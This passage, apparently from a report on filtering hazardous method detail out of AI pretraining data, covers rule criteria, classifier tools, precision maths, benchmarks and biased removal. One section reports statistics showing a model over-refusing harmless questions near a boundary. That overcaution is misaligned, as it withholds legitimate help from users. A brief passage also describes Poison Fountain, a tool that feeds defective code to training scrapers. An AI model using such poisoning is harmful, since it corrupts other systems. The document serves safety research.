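Some people argue that withholding text hardly matters, because reading does not make anyone competent. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. A hollandaise recipe can tell a cook to add the butter in a thin stream, but it takes a few ruined batches to learn how thin, and what the sauce looks like just before it splits. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none had managed it from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

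If weapons work is like that, a filter removes text that was never enough by itself, along with useful science. Warren made much the same point in the Progressive case, noting the need for factories and skilled teams, but he granted the injunction anyway. Text that isn't enough for a beginner to succeed may still save an expert months of failed attempts. The advisory board noted that both H5N1 studies relied on well-known techniques, so another flu laboratory would mainly have lacked the specific results.

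A chatbot may also weaken the argument, because it can give some of the help that Collins's laboratories needed from a colleague. A user can describe a failed attempt and ask what went wrong, which is not possible with a journal article. But a chatbot cannot give the user manual skill, and we cannot tell from the four cases how much of a teacher's job it can take over.

How much practice matters also depends on the field. A hydrogen bomb needs an industry behind it, and altering a virus needs a laboratory and training. With a software flaw, a good description may be nearly all an attacker needs, since anyone with a computer can try it and AI tools now supply much of the skill. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore a reason to expect less from filtering nuclear text than from filtering biology text, but it is hardly a reason to be less careful with text about software flaws.

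### What a training filter can copy

A pretraining filter is closest to permanent secrecy, because a finished model does not gain the missing text over time. Like the born-secret rule, it applies a definition to documents that no official or employee has read. But unlike the law, it controls only what the model trains on. The text stays on the web, where anyone can find it and paste it into a conversation with the model.

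This weakness also gives a filter one advantage over an injunction. Once the newspapers had printed the letters, the court had nothing left to protect. A filter can still do some good after publication, provided that it catches the new copies, because its purpose is to keep the model from explaining the method. The harder problem is that a model may piece a method together, as Morland did, using texts that the filter has let through.

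The Department of Energy thought the list of public sources in the Argonne letter was worth classifying. A developer who published a list of the documents its filter had removed would be giving people a similar guide.

A filter can do half of what the advisory board wanted in 2011. If it cuts passages rather than whole documents, it can keep the finding that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals and remove the method. The other half, getting the details to vaccine researchers, needs a separate channel, such as the specialist database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest or a different model for vetted users. Anthropic offers security teams such a model in the program that CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes. An open-weight developer can't limit either one to vetted users, so it is roughly where the board was in early 2012. The journals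 were right to insist on the channel first, because nobody has much reason to build it once the cuts have been made.

Delayed disclosure is the hardest of these practices to copy. Project Zero can set a publication date for every flaw, but a model trained without a document won't learn its contents once the danger has passed unless someone trains it further. Developers can instead review the filtering rule before training each new model and let material back in once a vaccine, antitoxin or patch exists. The toxin case supports scheduling these reviews, because the reason for withholding the sequence turned out to be wrong and outsiders had to discover the error. It is also easier to add knowledge to a model than to remove it. The advisory board could switch from withholding to publishing, but it could not have withheld the work after publication, which is a reason to leave material out at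 first when experts disagree.

Filtering is unlikely to achieve much for individual software flaws. With disclosure limits of 30 or 45 days, the details of most flaws will be public before a model trained on that month's text reaches users. A strong model may not need the description, because it can find the flaw by reading the code. Linux maintainers have received reports of flaws found this way.

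## Write the rule: which details to exclude

To build a filter, reviewers label some documents "remove" and others "keep", a classifier learns from the labels, and a program applies the classifier to hundreds of millions of pages that nobody will read. If two reviewers would label the same page differently, the classifier learns from both labels. So the developer first needs a written rule precise enough that two people working separately would usually make the same decision.

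### Information hazards

The usual term for what such a rule covers is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter here. A data hazard is specific information, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is risky even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something already public, which saves an attacker from searching through many ways of doing harm.

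Method detail is a data hazard. Filtering it out leaves ideas in place, including the knowledge that something is possible. A developer could remove those ideas only by removing the whole topic. The rule itself can create an attention hazard, because publishing exact examples of the details a developer fears most would rank them for attackers. Reviewers still need examples, so the developer can publish the rule by category and keep the worked examples in a restricted annex.

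The rule should treat a plausible recipe as if it works, because a reviewer usually can't tell whether it does and shouldn't try to find out. This makes the rule broader than Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

Bostrom also argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information does more good than harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A rule can allow for this by keeping texts by default, so that a reviewer needs a reason to remove one.

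### Six criteria

**Severity** comes first because how strictly to apply the rest depends on it. Even a fragment of a method may be reason enough to remove a passage if the act could kill thousands of people, while full instructions may not be if the worst outcome is a modest theft.

**Specificity** separates a passage about hollandaise from a recipe for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the model's answers. A dual-use request may be safe to answer at a high level but dangerous if the answer is "sufficiently detailed or actionable". A reviewer can ask whether reading the passage would let someone do something they couldn't do before.

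**Completeness** is harder to judge, because a reviewer sees one document and a model learns from all of them. A text that covers one step out of ten looks harmless alone. For the most severe harms, it makes more sense to check whether a text supplies a step that is hard to get past than whether it is complete. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio, takes this approach. It sorts biology into three sets: a very narrow one to leave out of training data and refuse to general users, a set of dual-use research methods for vetted scientists, and a broad one that a model should always discuss. The narrow set includes single steps, such as getting around the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA.

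A fourth criterion is **how much of the detail's use is harmful**. Most texts also have harmless uses, but the proportion varies a lot. A guide to evading the police has a smaller share of innocent readers than a guide to sterilizing equipment.

**How easily people can find the detail elsewhere** is the criterion developers most often cite for not filtering. It is a poor reason to keep a particular passage, because filtering can do some good even after the passage has been published, although a filter is likely to miss some copies of a text that appears on thousands of sites.

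Developers also apply the argument to whole models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. On most biology tests, some existing open model already came close to that copy. The company Reflection likewise judged its open-weight model Beam by whether it added to the risk from comparable models. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to filter first.

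The last criterion is **who would lose out if the detail were removed**, and reviewers should name those people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, one annotator wanted to keep a sentence because removing it would deprive people with a medical condition of some health information. A reviewer who thinks only about attackers would overlook those readers. The loss is smaller if the people affected can get the information from a specialist source.

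These criteria could combine into a rule like this one:

*Remove a passage if it is specific enough to act on and either covers the whole of a seriously harmful act or supplies a scarce step toward mass casualties. Keep it anyway if people with a legitimate need would lose something they can't readily get elsewhere, unless the act could cause mass casualties.*

The rule deliberately leaves out whether a detail is already available online. Availability helps a developer decide which categories are worth filtering, but two reviewers who searched the web for different lengths of time would reach different answers about the same detail.

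### Checking that reviewers agree

A developer can measure whether a rule is clear by having two people apply it and comparing their labels. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of judging harmful content, independently labeled 491 web pages using written guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. This is slightly below the 0.8 that many researchers want before they rely on labels. The experts then discussed the pages they had disagreed on and refined the guidelines. Marshall and colleagues used a stricter process, in which fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 test questions and each question had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus.

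Reviewers are easier to correct when they score each criterion separately instead of giving one overall verdict. If they agree on how specific a detail is but disagree on who would lose out if it were excluded, the developer knows which part of the rule to rewrite.

The Microsoft scheme also shows how easily a rule can measure the wrong thing. It sorts pages into safe, topical and toxic, and separates topical from toxic largely by intent, meaning whether a page discusses a harm or promotes it. It therefore keeps tutorials in ethical hacking as topical, although some contain a great deal of method detail. Intent is a sensible test for hate speech, where much of the harm comes from the attitude expressed, but not for method detail.

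Still, the scheme gives an idea of how much harmless material a rule by topic would delete. In the web collections that Mendu and colleagues examined, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and another 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. A filter that could not tell the two apart would also delete the topical pages, which include news, research and health advice.

### Six categories

The table applies the draft rule to six kinds of harm.

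| Category | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Amounts, steps and fixes for making, obtaining or spreading a weapon, including single scarce steps | History, treaties, health effects, detection, treatment, general science |
| Explosives | Complete instructions for making or using a device | Principles, industrial safety rules, accident reports |
| Suicide methods | Any description specific enough to act on, and comparisons of methods | Warning signs, crisis lines, recovery stories, prevention research |
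| Illegal drug production | Complete production instructions | Effects, risks, interactions, overdose treatment, ordinary chemistry |
| Cyberattack | Ready-to-run malicious programs with instructions for using them | Reports of flaws, security courses, testing tools, ordinary code |
| Child sexual abuse material | All of it, whatever the level of detail | Law, research, prevention advice, survivors' accounts |

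The rule removes a description of a single step only for CBRN weapons, because the possible harm is so large. It also removes complete instructions for explosives, which kill fewer people at a time but require much less skill, so the instructions take a beginner much closer to an attack. Mining and demolition firms would lose little, because they can train their staff from their own manuals.

The rule usually allows less detail for more severe harms, but suicide is an exception. One death is a smaller harm than a massacre, but a person in crisis may lack only a single fact, which is why WHO asks reporters to leave out so much. Almost nobody with a legitimate need would miss a comparison of suicide methods from the open web.

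Drug production overlaps with the chemistry of ordinary medicines, so the rule removes only complete instructions. Information about doses and dangerous combinations stays because it helps keep people who already use drugs alive. Reviewers also have to separate method detail from other content they may dislike. In the *Epistemic Injustice* audit, annotators marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including shop text for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters had let through. This rule keeps such advertisements because they contain no production instructions, so a developer who wants to remove drug marketing needs a separate rule.

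Cyberattack detail is the hardest to separate from ordinary work. Network defenders have to know how attackers get in, and often run the same tools to check. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper behind the public test of proxy knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) concede that removing cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Some of the test questions cover reading source code, interpreting network traffic and knowing what common security tools do, much of which a competent programmer needs anyway.

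Li and colleagues point out that skilled people can take years to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, but that people with far less skill can use the program once someone packages it for them. The best candidates for removal are therefore packaged attacks with instructions, which are a narrow class. Security firms that study these attacks can keep their own collections.

Child sexual abuse material belongs on the list because possessing it is a crime in many countries and every copy continues the abuse of the child it shows. The developer doesn't need to consider how detailed it is, how easy it is to find or who would miss it. The GPT-5 card says OpenAI's filters are meant to keep out sexual content involving minors. Written advice on how to abuse a child is method detail, and the ordinary criteria clearly exclude it.

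### Three borderline documents

A toxicology textbook explains in detail how substances poison people, at what dose, and how to treat poisoning. It usually includes little about making or delivering a poison, so it is far from a complete guide to a weapon. Emergency doctors and poison-control staff would lose a great deal without it.

The textbook is harder to judge under the suicide category, because a dose can be exactly the fact that WHO asks reporters to omit. Careful reviewers could disagree, but the better decision is to keep the book, since a nurse or a parent can use the same figure to recognize an emergency. The model should also be trained to respond well when a user seems to be at risk. A passage that compares substances for the purpose of self-harm should still be excluded.

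A court report describes what a defendant did, sometimes with expert evidence about how. Most of the pages that Mendu and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged were similar, in that they reported an incident and repeated hateful or violent material without endorsing it. A rule about method detail is easier to apply, because the reviewer can ignore the crime's horror and look for usable steps. Most reports have none, and the public has a strong interest in knowing what happens in its courts. If an exhibit reproduces working instructions, the reviewer should mark that passage for removal and keep the rest. If a developer's software can delete only whole documents, then for most crimes the developer should keep the judgment with its exhibit, unless the exhibit concerns mass casualties.

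A laboratory protocol is specific and complete by design and gives no indication of intent, so a reviewer can't use level of detail or intent to decide whether to exclude it. The decision depends on the subject. The rule keeps a protocol for growing baker's yeast and excludes one for a step in the narrowest *BioTIER* set, even though the exclusion will inconvenience some legitimate scientists.

The difficult cases are in the middle set, which includes general methods for engineering and measuring viruses. Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers use a model trained on these methods, but an open-weight developer can't restrict access this way. It is sensible for such a developer to remove the protocols closest to pandemic pathogens, keep those that any molecular biology course teaches, and have a specialist review the rest.

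### Where WMDP draws the line

People who write a test of dangerous knowledge must decide which details to include, much as people who build a filter must decide which to exclude. The test questions need to measure what a model knows without teaching anyone how to build a weapon. For the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three colors. Green is general science that a model should keep, red is directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for a pathogen, and yellow lies between them. WMDP tests only yellow knowledge.

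Li and colleagues chose three kinds of yellow questions. Some cover precursors, the knowledge a person would need first. Others cover neighbors, which are close to the dangerous material without including it, and the rest cover components, such as one part of a cyberweapon. They reasoned that a model without the yellow knowledge very likely lacks the red knowledge too. They mostly chose offensive knowledge and avoided defensive subjects such as biosafety, because they did not want anyone to use the test to remove those subjects from a model.

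The paper describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives the number as 3,668. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and any question that an expert flagged as sensitive was removed immediately. In biology and chemistry, two more experts then judged whether each question was sensitive, and outside lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

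This process removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them as a private check on the proxy. They tested two models on the public and private questions, before and after trying to erase the hazardous knowledge, and accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. That supports the claim that yellow knowledge tracks something more dangerous, though the test was small and the same writers produced both sets. The result also doesn't show that a high-scoring model is dangerous because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a working sequence.

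Erasing yellow knowledge from the models also made them worse at introductory virology and computer security. The researchers did not try this for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

Filter designers draw this line in different places. O'Brien and colleagues generated their list of biology terms from 24,453 documents in the collection that accompanies WMDP, and their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. *BioTIER*'s narrowest set covers what Marshall and colleagues call a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge. Developers who choose the wide line are betting that a model could otherwise rebuild red knowledge from yellow, while those who choose the narrow line are betting that it mostly can't, or that the wide line would take too much from vaccine researchers. The written rule should specify which line it uses, because a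 reviewer trained on one will mislabel documents under the other.

### Graded levels for biological data

Some of the information that worries biosecurity researchers is not prose at all. Specialized biology models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, and a rule about amounts and steps does not fit a table of numbers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for it. They define each level by what a model could learn from the data:

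- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
- Level 2 covers traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect.
- Level 3 covers traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread and how they escape immunity.
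- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the known natural forms.

The names echo the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unconnected. Controls grow stricter with each level, from logs of who used the data to secure research environments, where scientists send their code to the data and only checked results come out. Many of the same people made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

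The scheme applies to newly created data, since data that is already public can't realistically be recalled. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Sharing matters most during an outbreak, so this exemption is useful only if it takes effect within days.

They acknowledge a weakness in the levels, which assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. On that assumption, measurements of how a virus behaves are much more dangerous than its sequence alone. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences, without such measurements. If that becomes common, the levels will need redrawing.

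The US National Academies favor a lighter approach. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of one chapter of their *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), explains that the academies want governments to invest in biological databases and watch for worrying new ones, without restricting data broadly. Both camps single out collections that link a virus's sequence to how it spreads or causes disease as the data to watch. The academies note that few such collections exist, which makes narrow controls less burdensome now than they would be later.

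A rule for text can be defined the way the levels are, based on what a model could do after training on a document. This fits the filter's purpose better than a rule based on the document's topic.

### What developers and regulators specify

Developers' published statements are much vaguer than any of these schemes. OpenAI's passage on the CBRN filters it reused for its open-weight models gives no criteria, threshold or amount removed. The relevant passage in the GPT-5 card mentions safety classifiers and a moderation tool that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content", but does not mention weapons.

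Google's policies for its open-weight Gemma 4 models forbid instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). But the data filtering described in the report is for personal information and "other sensitive data", and it is unclear whether that phrase includes detailed descriptions of harmful methods.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is franker, describing filters for individual harms as future work. Without such filters, Beam answered 52% of the text questions correctly on a test of practical virology, on which human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection still rated the model's effect on biological risk as limited, partly because other open models did about as well.

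Companies also disagree about which questions models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues put their questions to 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that models should not answer for a general user, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Only 10 of the 398 restricted questions were consistently refused by all 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also too strict at times, answering only 76.3% of the questions that every model should answer. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions about topics near the boundary. These results measure refusals, and a company might filter training data by a different standard, but they make it unlikely that the industry shares an unwritten rule.

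Regulators have not written such a rule either. Companies can sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models, but lets developers decide what to filter. On its documentation form, developers describe how they detect unsuitable data sources, with child sexual abuse material given as an example.

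Under TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, providers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People must then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must pass. Checks by keyword or classifier must cover at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. Most of the 31 risks the document lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A national standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect in November 2025.

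Pass rates work for common problems. A sample of 4,000 items can pass with 160 failures, but detailed descriptions of harmful methods are far rarer than that. If one document in 100,000 contained them, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including even one such document. A training set could therefore meet the Chinese figures and still contain every weapons manual on the web.

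### What a usable disclosure would contain

Developers have a good reason to keep some of their rule private, but that reason does not cover most of what they leave out. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "data safety report card" for training collections. It shows how safety scores are distributed across a sample of the data, and how often material from each harmful category appears per million tokens. That would let outsiders compare two collections. It would not tell them what the developer removed or why, so a fuller disclosure would add:

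- the rule for each category, including what the developer decided to keep
- which data the filter covered, with web text, specialist sources and fine-tuning data listed separately
- the share of documents and tokens removed from each source
- how well two reviewers agreed, and the filter's precision and recall on documents they had labeled
- the threshold, and who decided it
- test scores in the forget and retain domains, ideally beside those of an unfiltered model
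- the date of the last review, and anything that the developer has let back in.

O'Brien and colleagues published much of this, along with their code and models. They could do that partly because they filtered proxy knowledge, which WMDP's designers had already judged safe to discuss. A company that filters more dangerous material should not publish its term list, its labeled examples or the addresses of removed documents.

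It can still publish the numbers. Marshall and colleagues found one high-risk theme on which most of the 52 models answered every question. They reported the failure rates so developers would know there was a gap to close, but publicly identified the theme only by a code.

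## Find the documents that break the rule

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on about 410 million web documents, so a program has to apply the rule. Developers judge such a program mainly by its recall, the share of all harmful documents that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful. They need both measures because a program that flagged every document would have perfect recall but very low precision.

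### The tools, from cheapest to dearest

A word list is the filter that takes the least compute. To build theirs, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers and then check each term again. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from papers on the knowledge they wanted to remove, which left 6,178 terms. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it should have, but when the test included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were correct matches. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar list for text about AI systems, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Its developers built it for an experiment in which they wanted to miss as little as possible, and they consider the method unsuitable for training commercial models.

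Word-statistics classifiers take slightly more compute. FastText, a common one, learns from labeled examples how strongly each word, or pair of neighboring words, indicates harmful text. This means it can treat a word as more worrying when it appears next to certain other words. But it adds up these signals without taking into account what the sentence means, so it has trouble distinguishing a manual from a report about the manual.

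A small language model can use the surrounding text to tell, for instance, whether "virus" refers to biology or computer security. Developers take a model with perhaps a few hundred million parameters and fine-tune it on labeled documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that a 224-million-parameter model they had pretrained for the task identified medical text better than a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Pretraining a model for the task can therefore improve a filter without making it larger.

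Large models need no special training, because a developer can write the rule into the prompt and ask whether a document breaks it. This is expensive, since each document requires a long prompt to a costly model. Instructions refined on one model can also work much worse on another. Mendu and colleagues refined theirs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found 79% of the toxic pages in their test. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and its smaller Gemma 2 found 23%.

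Developers often use the large model to label training examples for a smaller one instead. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, then trained a model of 149 million parameters on a selection of them. The small model had 88% precision and 81% recall. But GPT-4o had also labeled the test pages, so these scores count the small model as correct when it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes.

Another method compares how well two language models predict the same document. One is an ordinary model, and the other is a copy that developers have trained further on harmful text. The score for a document *x* is

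score(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | specialized model) − log *p*(*x* | ordinary model)

A high score means that the extra training made the document easier to predict, so it probably resembles the harmful text. The subtraction is important because both models predict some text easily, such as boilerplate, whatever its subject. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same comparison to choose good training data. It scored documents with models of 150 million parameters. A model eight times larger, trained on the selected text, predicted books as well as one trained on 25 times as much random text. A filter would remove the high-scoring documents instead of keeping them. Small models can evidently do the scoring for a larger one, but the developer must run two of them over every document and secure the one given extra training on harmful text.

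All these tools look for text *about* a subject, which is not quite the same as text that teaches a model the subject. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 130 million tokens, then worked backward through the training run to estimate how much each token had helped it answer questions from WMDP, the public test of proxy knowledge. Retraining without the most helpful 10% of tokens raised the model's error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Working back through a full pretraining run would take a great deal of compute, so for now the method is more useful for checking, on a small collection, a classifier that needs less compute.

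### Passing documents from one tool to the next

Developers can combine the tools in a cascade, in which a quick test clears most documents and a better one checks the rest. O'Brien and colleagues put documents with fewer than two terms from a word list straight into the training set, then scored the remaining 8% with a fine-tuned ModernBERT model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics chips. Filtering and building the classifier together used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

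A cascade can't recover what its first stage misses. If a list catches 98% of the harmful documents and the classifier flags 95% of those, the overall recall is about 93%. The first stage should therefore flag far more documents than are harmful. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) follows this principle to separate requests for malicious programs from questions about security. Its first filter removed only prompts that could not be requests for code, and a panel of five large models from different companies judged the remaining 3,133. The project measured how often the models agreed with one another but not with people, so it would not have detected a mistake that all five made.

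The developer also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removed even some documents that ModernBERT scored as very probably harmless. This threshold removed about 5% of the specialist documents used late in training, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

### Why rare documents make precision hard

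Suppose a collection holds one billion documents and 0.1% of them, or one million, are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall flags 950,000 of these. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9.99 million of the 999 million harmless documents. Its precision is then 950,000 ÷ 10,940,000, or about 9%.

| False alarm rate | Harmful documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
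| 1% | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950,000 | 99,900 | 90% |

A second stage that cleared nine in ten of the false alarms without clearing any harmful documents would move the filter from the first row to the second. Losing 9.99 million harmless documents would shrink the whole collection by only 1%. But the mistakes are concentrated in subjects close to the forbidden one, so a biology filter might remove much of the text on infectious disease.

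A filter's precision depends on the mix of documents it is tested on. In O'Brien and colleagues' test set, over a third of the documents were ones the filter should remove, and many of the others were biology papers or web pages that the word list had already flagged. Their figures imply that the list wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents, yet it flagged only about 8% of the real pretraining collection. The harmless test documents were much harder to classify than typical web pages, which lowers precision, but harmful documents were also much more common in the test, which raises it.

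Developers can raise precision by raising the threshold, but then more harmful documents get through, and Glarou and Jaggi point out that the model learns from those as it does from any others. Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier was accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They also found that a low threshold can make up for a mediocre classifier if the developer trains a large enough model. The low threshold removes nearly all the harmful text and much of the useful text, but a large model learns enough from what remains. However, their models also did somewhat worse on everything else.

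### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Anthropic compared most of these tools on CBRN text and then trained models on the filtered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried:

- a list of harmful names, which scored a document by how densely the names occurred
- a fastText classifier
- a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples
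- the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful CBRN content
- the comparison between a specialized model and an ordinary one.

They had no labeled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A version of Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

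They ranked the classifiers, apart from the list of names, by F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The prompted Sonnet classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. A filter with a high test score can perform much worse in use. The classifier in the first row of the table would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, but only 0.16 on the billion documents.

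Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. They tested that model alone, alongside the list of names, and with the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step. They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered set came from a larger initial pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

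The small model alone was the best filter. Filtering with it at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (both ± 0.4 points). The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Filtering therefore cut the model's advantage over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8, a 33% reduction. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

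The effect is real but modest. The unfiltered model scored low on the subject to begin with, and filtering removed only a third of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also seem to have picked the threshold after trying several on the same tests, which would make the result look slightly better than it is.

Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the filter, probably because the small model already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted Sonnet classifier, which had performed best on the generated documents, made the filter worse. Models trained on the filtered data gained a little CBRN knowledge instead of losing any.

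Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The test documents were a chatbot's tidy answers to exam questions, while real pretraining documents are web pages of every kind, so the ranking on the test documents did not carry over. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to put into a prompt, whereas the small model could learn it from examples. In a cascade, a second step that wrongly clears a harmful document returns it to the training set, which would explain why the filter stopped working. The slight gain in CBRN knowledge is harder to explain and may be noise.

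### Where filters fail, and how it shows

Anthropic discovered the mismatch only after training the models. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem because nearly all their labeled examples were scientific papers. They tried to correct it by having a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and by adding about 75,000 web documents that a larger model had labeled. Their filter still removed an article on oil prices during a wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked like false alarms. Reading a few removed documents from each source quickly reveals such mistakes.

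Filters make errors in both directions on text in **other languages**. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and it removed English–French translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring. Missing harmful text is more serious and much harder to notice, because an English word list will pass a weapons manual in Portuguese without sending it to the classifier. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used a Portuguese list of offensive words and trained its own toxicity classifier. A developer can check for missed documents by translating labeled test documents and seeing whether recall falls.

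Old papers often reach the web as scans, which software turns into text with misspelled and missing words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the biggest single source in C4, a widely used web collection, was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require languages other than English, so many were machine translations, and some older ones were also scans. A filter that searches for exact terms will miss misspelled ones. Running it on scanned and clean copies of the same papers would show how many of the scanned ones it misses.

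**Code** is difficult to filter because a harmful program can look like any other. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a related case, Poison Fountain, a tool that serves defective code to the programs that collect AI training data. The standard filter for StarCoder2, a coding model, let through 93.6% of this code, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the sample. That filter checks surface quality and was not designed to detect harm. But a harm filter trained on prose also has little beyond surface features to judge code by, so a developer needs examples of malicious code or information about where the code came from.

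**A harmful passage inside a harmless document** can escape a filter that scores by density, as Anthropic's list of names did, because the rest of the text dilutes it. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. That catches more passages but also removes more long, harmless documents. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of chunks, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless book of 50 chunks has about a 39% chance of removal. A removal rate that climbs with document length is a sign of this problem. Labeling single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, avoids much of this loss.

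Short passages matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments of it in English documents.

### Filters that remove text by and about minorities

The word list used to filter C4 is the best-known example of biased removal. The list was first intended to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, but C4's makers dropped any page that contained a word on it. Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the dropped pages and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. The others included pages on science, medicine, law and politics.

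Dodge and colleagues also used a program trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Among pages with identity terms, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. They recommend against filtering web text with such lists.

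Later audits found the same pattern in other samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to a 2024 web crawl. The C4 list removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* looked at sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often, because it had few of the words used about them. The words a list's makers think of have a lot of influence on which groups lose text.

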